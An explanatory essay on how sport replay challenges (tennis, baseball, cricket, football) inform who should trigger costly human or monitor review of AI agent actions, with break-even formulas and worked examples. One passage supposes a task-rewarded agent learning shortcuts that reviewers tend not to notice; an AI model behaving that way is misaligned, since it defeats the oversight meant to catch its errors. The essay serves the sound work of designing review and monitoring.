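# Who should trigger costly review of AI agents, and how often: lessons from replay challenges in sport

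## How limited review works in sport, and what corresponds to it in AI agents

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually a language model with access to tools, that carries out a task through a series of actions. It may edit files, run commands, send messages or make payments. A long task can take hundreds of these actions, and some will be wrong. A person who knows the work could catch many of the errors by checking every action carefully, but that is slow. If an agent takes 2,000 actions in a day and a reviewer needs five minutes for each, the reviewer can check only 96 in an eight-hour day, fewer than 5%. The organisation running the agent has to decide who picks those 96 and whether 96 is the right number, knowing that some errors among the other 1,904 will go unnoticed.

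Umpires and referees work under a similar constraint. They make many quick decisions in a match. Video or ball tracking could settle a lot of these more accurately, but stopping play for each one would ruin the match. Several sports therefore allow a small number of reviews and set rules for who may request them.

### One tennis challenge

Suppose a tennis player hits a shot that the line judge calls out. The line judge is the *decision-maker*, whose decision may be reviewed. Both the player, who loses the point, and the opponent, who wins it, are *affected parties*. The player thinks the ball touched the line and, with only a few seconds to decide and no replay to look at, tells the chair umpire that they challenge the call. The player is therefore also the *trigger*, the person, system or random draw that sends a decision to review. Hawk-Eye, a system that reconstructs the ball's path from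 several cameras, then shows where the ball landed, and its result is final. Hawk-Eye is the *reviewer*, the slower, costlier and usually more accurate judge.

A *review budget* limits the player's challenges. In professional tennis it has usually been three incorrect challenges per set, with one more in a tie-break. If Hawk-Eye shows the ball was in, the player still has three, because a correct challenge is not deducted from the budget. This rule is the *refund*. If the ball was out, the player has two left. After a third incorrect challenge, the player must accept every later call in that set, even a clearly wrong one.

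Much of professional tennis no longer works this way. The men's tour moved its tournaments to automatic line calling in 2025, and Wimbledon dropped its line judges the same year. Cameras now call every ball as it lands, so players don't need to request a review. Limiting reviews made sense when an accurate call required interrupting play, but became unnecessary once cameras could make accurate calls without extra delay.

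South Korea's baseball league has let a machine call every pitch since 2024, while Major League Baseball (MLB) in North America adopted the same technology in 2026 but uses it only when a player challenges a call. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve seasons of umpires' calls, cites earlier work that attributes MLB's choice partly to cost and feasibility and partly to a wish to keep gamesmanship in the sport. MLB's budget of two challenges per team is therefore poor evidence of how many reviews an organisation should buy when reviews are expensive, but much better evidence of how people behave once the number is fixed.

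### The rules of each system

MLB's Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS) covers pitches the batter does not swing at. The umpire calls each one a strike if it crossed a set zone over home plate and a ball if it did not. Under the rules on the *ABS Dashboard* of Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge a call, and managers and coaches may not take part. A team loses a challenge only if the challenge fails. A team that reaches extra innings with none left gets one for each extra inning, and ESPN's *MLB unveils ABS challenge system guidelines for 2026 season* adds that these do not accumulate.

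In the National Football League (NFL), requests for review come from the bench. Until 2026, only the head coach could throw the red flag that starts a challenge. Reuters' *NFL to allow head coaches to tap staff member for challenges* (2026) describes a new rule that lets the coach assign the job to one staff member for the whole game. Each team gets two challenges, and a third if it wins one of the first two, according to the league's news page, *NFL to allow head coaches to designate an assistant*. A baseball catcher has to decide alone and immediately, whereas an NFL coach typically consults staff in the coaches' booth, as the same league page notes.

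Under cricket's Decision Review System (DRS), players may ask the third umpire, an official with access to replays, to consider a decision, and the on-field umpires may also consult the third umpire, according to Cricket World Cup's *Decision Review System (DRS)*.

Association football has two video review systems. In the better-known one, an official called the video assistant referee (VAR) watches the match on screens. The *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* from IFAB, the board that writes the laws of the game, requires the VAR to check every goal, penalty and red-card incident without any request from the teams, and to recommend a review when the footage points to a clear and obvious error. Football Video Support (FVS), the cheaper system, has no such official. Under the trial rules in FIFA's *What is Football Video Support?* (2024), the head coach requests a review by twirling a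 finger and handing a card to the fourth official, and the referee then watches the replay.

| System | Who asks | How many requests | Refund | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis, challenge system | The player | Three incorrect challenges per set, one more in a tie-break | Yes, if the call changes | Hawk-Eye |
| Tennis, automatic calling | Nobody | None needed for line calls | Does not apply | The tracking system, on every ball |
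| Cricket, DRS | The batter or the fielding captain; umpires may also consult | Three unsuccessful reviews per innings in Test matches, two in shorter internationals | Yes, if the decision changes or ball tracking finds the margin too fine to overturn it | The third umpire |
| Baseball, ABS | The batter, pitcher or catcher | Two per team; one per extra inning for a team with none left | Yes, if the call changes | The tracking system |
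| American football, coach's challenge (NFL) | The head coach or one designee | Two per team | In part: one success earns a third challenge | The league's officiating staff |
| Association football, VAR | No team; the VAR recommends and the referee starts the review | No limit | Does not apply | The referee |
| Association football, FVS | The head coach | Two per team, a third in extra time | Yes, if the decision changes | The referee |

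Money explains most of the difference between the two football systems. FIFA designed FVS for national associations that could not afford video officials and had only a few cameras. Nobody is paid to watch every incident, so FVS relies on coaches, who have the strongest reason to notice errors. Because coaches also have an interest in asking often, the rules cap their requests. FVS keeps one automatic check, in which the fourth official looks at the footage after each goal. Pierluigi Collina, who chairs FIFA's referees committee, said in FIFA's October 2025 account of the trials that FVS "should not be seen as VAR or as a modified version of it". Use of FVS is spreading. Italy's third division had played some 200 matches with it by October 2025, and iefimerida.gr's *Αλλάζει το VAR στην Αγγλία* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that the English Football League, which runs the three professional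 divisions below the Premier League, will give coaches two video challenges per match.

Each system also limits which decisions can be reviewed and for how long. ABS covers only balls and strikes. IFAB's *Changes to the Laws of the Game 2026/27* expanded VAR's list to include red cards that follow a clearly wrong second caution. An NFL coach must throw the flag before the next snap, and a football referee cannot go back to most decisions after play has restarted. Correcting a decision within these time limits causes little disruption, because no later play depends on it yet.

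Under the VAR protocol, a referee must always decide first, as if no VAR existed, and may not give "no decision" and leave the decision to the VAR. IFAB says that allowing this would make officials indecisive, lead to too many reviews, and leave a match in serious difficulty if the technology failed. Cricket is more lenient and lets umpires consult the third umpire on their own initiative. Anyone deploying an AI agent must likewise choose whether to make it decide first or let it ask for help whenever it is unsure.

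### Overturn rate and missed errors

Leagues and newspapers most often publish the *overturn rate*, the share of reviewed decisions that are reversed. It leaves out *missed errors*, the wrong decisions that nobody sent to review.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions on Monday and 50 of them are wrong. Users ask for a review of 20 actions, and a reviewer who makes no mistakes reverses 12. The overturn rate is 60%, but the review system missed 38 of the 50 errors, or 76%. On Tuesday the agent again makes 50 errors in 1,000 actions. Users ask for a review of 100 actions, and the reviewer reverses 40. The overturn rate falls to 40%, and the share of missed errors falls to 20%. The review system caught more than three times as many errors on Tuesday, with five times as many reviews, but someone who watched only the overturn rate would think it had done worse.

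In baseball's first season with ABS, players made 10,557 challenges and 5,686 of them succeeded, according to Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* put umpires' accuracy at 92.83% in 2025, the last season before challenges. The overturn rate is much higher than the umpires' error rate because players choose to challenge calls that look wrong.

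By a rough calculation, about four in five wrong calls stood. The records that Lee and colleagues used show about 150 called pitches per game. At 2025 accuracy, an umpire would get about 11 of those wrong, and challenges in 2026 reversed slightly more than two per game. This estimate gives only the order of magnitude, because it mixes two seasons, and both the official zone and the umpires' habits changed between them. Lee and colleagues also found more direct evidence that many errors went unchallenged. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team it hurt still had a challenge left, batters challenged between 19% and 30% of the time, and the fielding side between 31% and 65%.

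These comparisons are possible only because cameras also track unchallenged pitches. The operator of an AI agent usually has verdicts only on the actions that someone sent to review. To learn about the rest, the operator needs a *random audit*, a review of decisions chosen at random, regardless of whether anyone suspects a problem with them.

### Two ways to map sport onto AI

In the most obvious mapping, the agent is the umpire. If an agent that handles refunds for an online shop rejects a customer's claim, the refusal is the call, the customer and the shop are the affected parties, and the reviewer is an experienced employee or perhaps a slower, more capable model. Three triggers could bring the refusal to the reviewer. The customer can complain, as a tennis player challenges a call. An automatic monitor, a cheaper program that reads everything the agent does, can flag the refusal, as a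 VAR recommends a review. Or the agent can stop and ask, as a cricket umpire consults the third umpire. *Escalation* means sending an agent's action or question to the reviewer, before or after the action takes effect. *Self-referral* is escalation that the agent starts about its own decision.

In the other mapping, the monitor is the umpire and the agent is the player. Suppose a coding agent tries to run a command that deletes a directory, and an automatic monitor blocks it. The block corresponds to the umpire's call. The monitor decides quickly and can be wrong, and the agent may appeal to a human. The budget is the number of appeals the agent may make during a task.

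A tight review budget is a safety problem when the agent is the umpire, because once the budget runs out, the agent's remaining actions take effect unreviewed. When the monitor is the umpire, a tight budget is mostly a productivity problem. Once it runs out, the remaining blocks stand, so the agent loses some legitimate work but does nothing that the monitor flagged as dangerous.

In baseball, a wrongly called strike hurts the batter and a wrongly called ball hurts the fielding side, so every wrong call harms someone who has the right to contest it. An AI agent that can appeal a monitor's decisions has a reason to do so when the monitor blocks a harmless command, but not when it lets a harmful one through. Even perfect appeals will therefore show only where the monitor is too strict, and an operator who tuned the monitor on the results of appeals alone would make it steadily more permissive.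 Finding the harmful commands that the monitor allowed requires some other trigger for review.

Lee and colleagues suggest that their findings bear on other systems that combine human authority with selective review by an algorithm. In ABS, though, a machine reviews a human's call, while most deployments of agents reverse those roles. The lessons from baseball about how people decide whether to ask for a review should apply fairly well to human users and supervisors, but those about how umpires react to correction are a weaker guide to how a language model will react.

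### Where the comparison strains

Reviewers in sport are usually close to certain. The ABS system measures whether the ball touched the strike zone, which the rule defines as a rectangle 17 inches wide, with its top at 53.5% of the batter's height and its bottom at 27%. The verdict can therefore be wrong only if the tracking is wrong. There is no comparable definition of a safe change to a program or a wise email to a client, so two competent reviewers may disagree about an agent's work. VAR and FVS are more like agent review, because a referee must judge how hard a tackle was. They use a *standard for overturning*, a rule about how sure the reviewer must be before replacing the original decision. FIFA warns that FVS has so few cameras that its footage will often be inconclusive.

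In sport, two opposing sides also watch every decision as it happens. An agent's user may see only the finished product and none of the 400 steps behind it. The person harmed by an error is often not present at all. If an agent sends a customer's private data to the wrong supplier, for example, neither the user nor the supplier may have any reason to complain. Sometimes the user even benefits from the error, as when an agent understates the user's tax bill.

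The stakes of a single call in baseball are small and limited. Associated Press reported that Cincinnati gained 16.8 runs from challenges in 2026, the most of any team, which is about a tenth of a run per game over a 162-game season. Cleveland, at the bottom, lost 13.4. A limit that counts every review equally works tolerably when the decisions are of roughly similar importance. Most of an AI agent's actions are trivial, but one in ten thousand may wipe a database. For such an agent, a fixed number of reviews per day, allocated without regard to the damage each action could do, would be a bad rule.

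Reviews in sport are quick, and play stops until they finish. Play stops even for VAR reviews, which have no time limit because IFAB puts accuracy above speed. A human reviewer may need an hour to understand an AI agent's change to a large program. If the agent waits, the operator loses much of the speed that made the agent worth using. If it continues, it may take fifty more steps that depend on the one under review, and reversing that step alone will no longer fix the problem. Payments and sent messages cannot be taken back at all, so reviewing them is useful mainly before the agent acts.

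Finally, the leagues can generally assume that an official is trying to get the call right. Umpires make mistakes and have biases, but they do not normally plan their errors to avoid challenges. An agent rewarded in training for completing tasks may have learned to take shortcuts, and also learned which ones reviewers tend to notice. In that case, the actions that most need review could look the least suspicious. The records of honest umpires provide no direct evidence about this problem.

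## When a limited review is worth using

Anyone with a limited number of reviews has to choose, at each doubtful decision, whether to use one now or save it in case of a worse error later. Researchers have reduced this choice to a short rule and compared it with what professional tennis and baseball players do.

### The break-even rule

In *On the Optimality of Line Call Challenges in Professional Tennis*, Abramitzky, Einav and colleagues (2012) derived a rule for when a player who has just lost a point on a close call should challenge it. Let q be the player's estimate of the chance that Hawk-Eye will reverse the call. Let G be the gain from a reversal, measured as the rise in the player's chance of winning the match. Let L be the *option value*, which is the value of having one more unused review for later decisions. In tennis, L is the drop in the player's chance of winning the match from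 having one fewer challenge for the rest of the set.

A player who lets the call stand loses the point and keeps every challenge. A player who challenges gains G with probability q, and the refund means they keep the challenge as well. With probability 1 − q the challenge fails and costs them L. Challenging is the better choice when

q × G > (1 − q) × L

which is the same as saying that q must be higher than

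q* = L / (G + L).

This threshold is the *break-even probability*. When G and L are equal, the player needs to be more than 50% sure. When a reversal is worth nine times as much as the review, anything above 10% is enough. When an unspent review has no further use, L is zero and any chance of a reversal justifies a request.

The formula applies only if successful requests are refunded. If every request used up a review, successful or not, the threshold would rise to L/G. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's time, which is negligible for Hawk-Eye but not for a human expert checking an AI agent's work. If every review takes time worth c, whatever its outcome, the threshold becomes (L + c)/(G + L).

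Major League Baseball publishes a simplified version in Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation*, where L is always 0.2 runs. A call worth 0.3 runs therefore has a break-even probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3), or 40%. A fixed L is easy to remember, but a team's last challenge in the first inning is clearly worth more than a spare one in the ninth.

### Calculating the option value backwards

L, the later value of a review, is hard to find because it depends on how well the holder will use the review, which depends on what reviews will be worth later still. The solution is to work backwards from the last decision. An unused review has no value after that, so L is zero and the holder should request a review of anything doubtful. This determines what a review is worth just before the last decision, which is L for the second-to-last decision. That L gives the break-even probability for the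 second-to-last decision, and therefore the value of holding a review just before it. Repeating this step gives L for every earlier decision. The method is called dynamic programming.

Abramitzky and colleagues modelled whole tennis matches by working backward from the last point. In their model, a player wins each point with one fixed probability when serving and another when receiving, and no point influences the next. A won match has value 1 and a lost match value 0, so the value of any score is the player's chance of winning from there. A game tied at 40–40 can go on forever, so it has no last point to start from. For those scores, they guessed a strategy, calculated the values it produced, found the best strategy given those values, and repeated this until neither the strategy nor the values changed.

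Nadimpalli and Hasenbein (2013), in *When to challenge a call in tennis*, treated the same choice as a Markov decision process, a model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and the choice made. The player in their model tries to win the game, not the match. The model goes back to Nadimpalli's 2010 thesis, *An average cost Markov decision process model to decide when to challenge*, which varied the player's chance of winning a point, the share of calls open to challenge and the player's perception of those calls. With one challenge left, very weak and very strong players are sometimes better off not challenging. As a player's strength increases, the best choice can also switch more than once between challenging and not challenging.

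The formula allows these odd-looking results. When a player is almost certain to win or lose, neither one point nor one challenge changes the outcome much. G and L are then both tiny, but the break-even probability depends on their ratio, which can be high or low, so low stakes alone are not a reason to save a review.

### A worked example for an agent

Suppose an agent is working through a task, and its user may ask an expert to review a step. At each step, the agent has a 1-in-5 chance of doing something doubtful. When it does, the user estimates the probability q that the expert would overturn the action, and q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Every correction is worth 1, and only a failed request uses up a review.

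Write Vₖ(t) for the number of corrections the user can expect from k reviews with t steps left. With no reviews the user can correct nothing, so V₀ is always 0, and with no steps left every V is 0. The option value at a given step is the difference one review makes over the steps after it:

L = Vₖ(t − 1) − Vₖ₋₁(t − 1)

Asking about a doubtful action is worth q − (1 − q)L. This is 0 at the break-even probability, L/(1 + L), and rises in a straight line to 1 when q is 1. Below break-even the user does not ask and gains nothing. The average over all values of q is therefore the area of a triangle with height 1 and base 1/(1 + L), which is 1/(2(1 + L)). Since only one step in five contains a doubtful action, each step adds a fifth of that:

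Vₖ(t) = Vₖ(t − 1) + 0.1/(1 + L)

With one review, the value on the last step is 0.1. With two steps left it is 0.1 + 0.1/1.1, or 0.191, and with three it is 0.191 + 0.1/1.191, or 0.275. The same calculation gives 0.749 for ten steps. So a user who faces a doubtful action with ten steps still to come has an L of 0.749 and a break-even probability of 0.749/1.749, or about 43%.

With two reviews and two steps left, the user cannot run out before the last step, so the value is 0.2. With three steps left, it is 0.2 + 0.1/(1 + 0.2 − 0.191), or 0.299, and with ten it is 0.941. With ten steps left, the difference in value between having two reviews and having one, L, is about 0.19, so the break-even probability is 0.19/1.19, or about 16%.

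| Further steps to come | Value of one review | Value of two reviews | Break-even with one left | Break-even with two left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.191 | 0.200 | 16% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.275 | 0.299 | 22% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.427 | 0.493 | 30% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.941 | 43% | 16% |

Many agent tasks run much longer than ten steps. With 200 steps to come and one review left, the same calculation gives a break-even probability of about 84%, so the user should let most suspicious actions pass. That advice holds only if every correction is worth the same. If an action might delete a database, and correcting it were worth 10, a user with one review and ten steps to come should ask for a review whenever the probability is above 0.749/10.749, or 7%. For a formatting slip worth 0.1, the threshold is 88%.

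Careful rationing matters much more when reviews are scarce compared with doubtful actions. A simpler alternative to the rule is to request a review of every doubtful action until a request fails. Over ten steps, in which the user can expect one wrong action, a user with one review who does this will correct 0.651 errors on average, which is 87% of what the rule achieves. With two reviews, the same habit corrects 0.915 errors, or 97% of the best possible.

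### How tennis players used their challenges

Abramitzky and colleagues collected 2,784 challenges from 35 men's tournaments in 2006–2008, the first three years of the challenge system. Most of these tournaments allowed two incorrect challenges per set. The researchers excluded challenges with incomplete umpires' sheets and those where they could not tell who was serving. Players won 38% of the remaining 2,008.

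The sheets listed only the points that players had challenged, so the researchers could not directly measure how readily players challenged. They inferred it from the success rate. A player who challenges only when fairly sure will win most challenges. If the same player starts to challenge on weaker suspicion, the extra challenges will fail more often and lower the success rate. A lower success rate in some situation therefore suggests that players needed less certainty to challenge.

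This inference assumes that the distribution of players' chances of being right about a close call doesn't change with the score or the number of challenges left. The assumption would fail if players saw the ball less well when tired, or if line judges concentrated harder on big points. Challenges at those times would then succeed less often, even if players were no more willing to make them.

Players' challenges succeeded less often in situations where, in theory, they should challenge more freely. Players won 56% of their challenges when one side led the game 40–0, but 33% at 40–40, when the point matters more. They won 39% in ordinary games and 27% in tie-breaks. The tie-break figure reflects both the importance of the points and the low value of saving a challenge when the set is about to end. To separate these causes, the researchers used their match model to measure how much each point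 changed the chance of winning, and used the number of points still expected in the set as a guide to the option value of saving a challenge. With option value held constant, the success rate was six to eight percentage points lower for the most important tenth of challenged points than for the least important tenth.

Baseball's records of unchallenged pitches let us check this inference directly. FanGraphs' *An Early, Nerdy Look At The Challenge System* sorted the first 227 challenges of the 2026 season by how many runs a correction would be worth. The fielding side, nearly always the catcher, challenged 1.5% of the least valuable calls and won 63% of those challenges. It challenged 3.3% of the most valuable calls and won 45%. As the calls became more valuable, batters' challenge rate rose from 2.4% to 10.2%, while their success rate fell from 55% to 44% and then rose to 50%. The catchers'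 figures fit the tennis researchers' reasoning well. The batters' figures fit it only loosely, but they come from just 103 challenges.

Abramitzky and colleagues needed further assumptions to measure how close players came to the best strategy. They assumed that 2% of lost points included a close call, based on a count by other researchers who watched 57 matches on television. They also needed the success rate of a player who challenges every close call, which they estimated from 37 challenges on points that would otherwise have ended the set. Saving a challenge is worthless at that stage, so players should have been challenging every close call. Eleven of the 37 challenges succeeded, or 30%.

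On these assumptions, players' challenges raised their chance of winning a match by an average of 1.55 percentage points, 97% of what the optimal strategy would have added. If they had made as many challenges but ignored how important each point was, they would have gained only 75% of the optimal amount. They still challenged too rarely, with a success rate about six percentage points higher on average than optimal play would have produced. The researchers note that even challenging every close call until they ran out of challenges would have worked quite well.

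Players can ask too seldom and lose so little because setting the bar slightly too high gives up only requests near the break-even probability, where asking and not asking have almost the same value. Tennis players also rarely needed the challenges they saved. Tennis Abstract's *How Much Is a Challenge Worth?* simulated men's sets with three incorrect challenges allowed, assuming that a player challenges one point in sixty and wins 30% of the time. In about one set in 320, the player ran out of challenges and then missed a correctable call. Each miss reduced the chance of winning the set by 12 percentage points on average, so running out lost the player about one set in 2,600. When the player challenged almost twice as often and won 40% of the time, running out still lost only one set in 356.

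Other estimates of the value of challenges are much higher. In *Optimal challenges in tennis*, Clarke and Norman (2012) also used dynamic programming and likewise advised players to challenge more aggressively late in games and sets, and when behind. They calculated that optimal use raises a player's chance of winning an even five-set match to 59%. A Swinburne University news release on their work, *Strategic player challenges tip matches* (2012), gives 58% for a best-of-three match, compared with about 53% in Abramitzky and colleagues' model.

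The match records support the lower figure. In matches with at least one challenge, each player won about 0.7 challenges on average, and the average challenged point was worth about five percentage points in the chance of winning the match. Multiplying the two gives a gain of roughly four percentage points, not eight. Points matter more in an even match, but the higher estimate would be right only if players were missing a large share of the errors they could correct.

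There is some evidence that players avoid challenges for reasons outside the model. Players who were ahead in a match had higher success rates, which suggests that they challenged less readily. Success rates also seemed to fall in later sets, even though players get a new budget of challenges each set, but this difference could be chance. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that a failed challenge has a fixed downside, such as embarrassment or a reputation for poor sportsmanship, which matters less as the stakes rise. A user may likewise hold back from requesting a review to avoid bothering an expert with a false alarm.

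### How baseball players used theirs

In *Challenge or Pass?*, Pipping-Gamón, Sissman and colleagues (2026) applied the same rule to baseball's first season of ball-strike challenges, measuring the gain from a corrected call in runs. They used three earlier seasons to estimate how many runs a team scores in the rest of an inning from each of 288 combinations of runners, outs and count. The gain is the difference between the estimate after a ball and the estimate after a strike.

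Two first-inning calls show how much the gain from overturning a call can vary. With two outs, two runners on base and a full count, an umpire called a third strike on Starling Marte of the Kansas City Royals. Tracking data put the pitch outside the zone, but Marte did not challenge and the inning ended. A reversal would have loaded the bases and been worth 0.782 runs. In another game, Nathaniel Lowe of the Cincinnati Reds successfully challenged a first-pitch strike with two outs and nobody on base, a correction worth 0.032 runs.

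Each team had two challenges, and losing one would have meant giving up about 0.09 runs in later corrections. The break-even probability was 0.090/(0.782 + 0.090), or 10.3%, for Marte and 0.085/(0.032 + 0.085), or 72.6%, for Lowe. Lowe's challenge succeeded, but he was right to ask only if he was at least 73% sure at the time. Baseball Savant's fixed penalty of 0.2 runs would give thresholds of 20% for Marte and 86% for Lowe, so a player who used it would have been too cautious by the model's standard.

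A player cannot see exactly where the ball crossed the plate, so the researchers modelled each player's impression as the true distance from the edge of the zone plus a random error. They estimated the size of the error from how sharply challenge rates rose as calls became more clearly wrong. The typical error was 2.9 inches for batters and 1.8 inches for pitchers and catchers. They then combined the impression with the fact that most called strikes are correct. Even if Marte had judged his pitch to be 2.4 inches outside, its tracked distance, the chance of an overturn would have been only 39%, so he could have thought the umpire was probably right and still have been wise to challenge.

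The researchers calculated the option value of having one or two challenges left for each inning, number of outs and side. They did this by following every team's sequence of called pitches, including the calls nobody challenged, through 1,442 games played before the mid-season break. They considered both sides of the game because a team uses the same two challenges for batting and fielding. For a home batter in the first inning with no outs and 0.10 runs at stake, the break-even probability is about 47% with two challenges left and 61% with one. Both thresholds fall as the game goes on.

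They then tested the policy on 983 later games without refitting it. The figures below are per game, for both teams combined. The number of successes is the product of the two rows above it.

| | Players' decisions | Computed policy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 4.59 | 6.14 |
| Overturn rate | 54.7% | 43.8% |
| Successful requests | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Runs per successful request | 0.180 | 0.199 |
| Runs recovered | 0.452 | 0.536 |

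The policy recovered 18.5% more runs than the players did, though it was right less often. A little over half of the improvement came from challenging calls that were worth more runs, and the rest from correcting more calls. A challenger who knew the exact location of every pitch would have recovered 1.347 runs. Better rationing of challenges therefore could not have recovered most of the runs that players missed, because nobody on the field could be sure enough that the calls involved were wrong.

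The policy outperformed the players by 0.084 runs per game, with a 95% interval from 0.065 to 0.103. This interval covers variation between games but not errors in fitting the model. The test also kept every recorded pitch as it was, although a corrected call would have changed what followed, so it measures the value of the corrections and not their effect on final scores. The researchers could not tell whether players had misjudged pitches or had judged them well and then chosen badly. In their main calculation, they assume that all the error came from misjudging pitches, but they show that the policy's total value is the same however the error is divided between the two causes, provided its overall size and bell-shaped distribution stay the same.

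Runs are also only a stand-in for winning. FanGraphs argues for using them because a team can't carry unused challenges into its next game, so it should recover as many runs as it can. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues point out that a model based on the chance of winning could value the same run differently depending on the score and the inning. Anyone applying the rule to an agent also has to decide what counts as a gain, since counting errors corrected and measuring harm avoided can favor reviewing different actions.

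### Why the shortfall was larger in baseball

Both studies found that players request reviews too rarely. Tennis players still got 97% of the value of the best strategy, while baseball players got 84% (0.452 of 0.536 runs).

Part of the gap probably comes from how many challenges each sport allows. A tennis player gets new challenges every set and seldom uses them all. A baseball team gets two for nine innings, in which it faces about 73 calls it could challenge. In the agent example, a crude strategy lost 3% of the value with two reviews and 13% with one, and baseball is closer to the one-review case.

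Baseball players also seem to pay too little attention to how many challenges they have left. Lee and colleagues compared teams with one and two challenges remaining when the information available to the player gave a similar chance of success. The teams challenged at nearly the same rate, except on calls that looked very likely to be wrong, which teams with two challenges left challenged somewhat more often. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* shows a similar pattern through mid-June. Over the first seven innings, teams with two challenges left won 57% of them and teams with one left won 58%, although teams with one left should have been clearly more selective. This comparison is imperfect because a team with one challenge left has already failed once and may have worse judges of the strike zone.

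Players did adjust as the game neared its end. Teams with two challenges left won 60% of their requests in the first inning and 36% in the ninth, when there is almost no reason to save a challenge.

Batters account for nearly three-quarters of baseball's shortfall. Pipping-Gamón and colleagues' figures imply that batters recovered 74% of what the policy would have recovered, while the fielding side recovered 92%, not far from the tennis result. Batters have a worse view of the pitch, but the policy already allows for that by assuming a larger error in their judgments. The remaining gap comes from how they acted on uncertain impressions, and most would have done better to challenge more often.

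The tennis figure may also be too favorable to the players. The estimated frequency of close calls came from a count of television coverage, which treated a call as close if the broadcaster showed a close-up replay. Players had challenged 85 of the 94 calls counted. Broadcasters have an obvious reason to show a replay when a player challenges, so the count probably missed errors that nobody challenged. The estimated success rate for challenging every close call is based on only 37 challenges, 11 of them successful, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 46%. Abramitzky and colleagues tried rates from 25% to 35%, and the players' share of the optimum ranged from 89% to almost 100%. Players challenged too rarely under every alternative the researchers tried, so that finding is more certain than the size of the shortfall.

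Baseball is probably a better guide to AI agents than tennis. It allows few reviews for many decisions, and the person asking for one often has a poor view of what happened. The baseball study also measured the calls that nobody challenged, while the tennis study relied on guesses about them.

### Why a high overturn rate is a poor target

Judging people by how often their requests succeed, or telling them to ask only when they are sure, can leave more errors uncorrected. In the agent example, a user with two reviews and ten steps who asks only when at least 80% certain succeeds in nine out of ten requests, but corrects just 0.36 errors on average. A user who asks about every doubtful action succeeds in only half of requests but corrects 0.92 errors on average.

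The overturn rate also doesn't measure how much each correction is worth. FanGraphs compared two challenges a catcher might make, valuing an unused challenge at 0.1 runs. The first has a 50% chance of reversing a call worth 0.7 runs, and the second has an 80% chance of reversing a call worth 0.1 runs. By the break-even rule, the first gains 0.30 runs on average and the second gains 0.06. FanGraphs calculated that even if the catcher could repeat the second challenge up to 25 times, stopping at the first failure, the series would gain only 0.29 runs.

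The overturn rate is also an average, while the break-even rule applies to the least certain request a person is willing to make. In the agent example, a user with two reviews and ten further steps should request a review whenever the chance of success is above 16%. Because q is spread evenly, these requests will succeed 58% of the time on average. An operator can't tell from that average whether the user is cautious enough or too cautious. The operator would learn more by recording how sure the user was at each request and looking at the least confident ones. If those still succeed far more often than the break-even probability, the user should request reviews more often.

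Baseball's official statistics now include a measure that accounts for missed challenges. For each player, Baseball Savant adds up the runs available from every wrong call the player could have challenged and reports the share recovered. Jonah Heim, the best catcher of 2026 by the site's estimate of value added, recovered 14.2 of a possible 26.8 runs, or 53%, compared with an average of 40% for catchers. A player who challenged only the most obvious errors would do badly on this measure, however high their overturn rate. The operator of an AI agent would need random audits to calculate something similar.

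## Review requested by the affected party

The break-even rule uses the requester's estimate of how likely a reversal is. The accuracy of that estimate depends on where the requester was standing and what they know that the decision-maker does not.

The people who stand to lose by a decision are well placed to request a review, because they already watch the decision without being paid to and have a reason to complain. They also tend to see it from a different position, so they can catch errors that a second official standing beside the first would repeat. But an error gets reviewed this way only if it hurts someone who can tell that something is wrong and thinks a review is worth requesting. Errors that suit everyone present, or that nobody could see, stay uncorrected.

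Success rates vary a good deal with the requester's role. The tennis figures below come from *Win at All Costs or Lose Gracefully in High-Stakes Competition?*, a study of 1,484 challenges by men and women from 2006 to 2008. For Test cricket, the five-day international game, Davis's *The art of the review* covers more than 2,100 reviews from 2009 to March 2017. Jayaraman's *Which team uses the DRS best?* (2020) covers another 1,141 from September 2017 to March 2020, of which 325 succeeded. The baseball figures are Associated Press totals for the 2026 season.

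| Who asks | Period | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis, men | 2006–2008 | 40% |
| Tennis, women | 2006–2008 | 33% |
| Cricket, batters | 2009–2017 | 34% |
| Cricket, fielding sides | 2009–2017 | 20% |
| Cricket, batters | 2017–2020 | 36% |
| Cricket, fielding sides | 2017–2020 | 22% |
| Baseball, catchers | 2026 | 59% |
| Baseball, batters | 2026 | 49% |
| Baseball, pitchers | 2026 | 40% |

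The success rate of challenges depends on how readily people challenge as well as how well they see the play, so comparing rates between sports is risky. Comparisons within a sport are safer, but the same problem can still affect them.

### Tennis: two people looking at the same ball

In *Perceptual uncertainty and line-call challenges in professional tennis* (2008), George Mather, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, used ball-tracking data and challenge records from the men's tour to study how many disputed line calls come simply from the limits of eyesight. The data covered 1,473 challenges by 246 players, according to Dolgin's *Game, set, matching umpire calls in tennis*. In 94% of the challenges, the ball landed within about four inches of the line.

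Mather then simulated the disputes. In the simulation, the player and the line judge each perceive the bounce's distance from the line with a random error drawn from a bell curve. If they disagree about whether the ball was in, the player challenges, and the ball's true position decides the outcome. The model reproduced the vast majority of real challenges. Players and judges both located the bounce to within 40 millimetres, and the judges were more reliable.

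The success rate fits that last finding. If players and judges saw equally well and players contested every disagreement, each would be right half the time. Players were right in 40% of their challenges. Real players choose which disagreements to pursue, so the 40% doesn't measure eyesight alone. Still, a challenger evidently doesn't have to see better than the official to be useful, as long as the two make different mistakes.

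Players may sometimes make the same mistakes as officials. People tend to see a moving object slightly further along its path than it really is, which would make a ball landing on the line look as if it had landed beyond it. David Whitney and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, looked for this effect at Wimbledon in 2007. According to the university's news release, *In game of tennis, seeing isn't always believing* (2008), three trained observers watched a random set of 4,457 points, checked them against instant replays and found 83 wrong calls. In 70 of these, an official had called a good ball out. The researchers advised players to concentrate their challenges on balls called out, but they also expected players to share the illusion, and a player who does will agree with many of the wrong calls.

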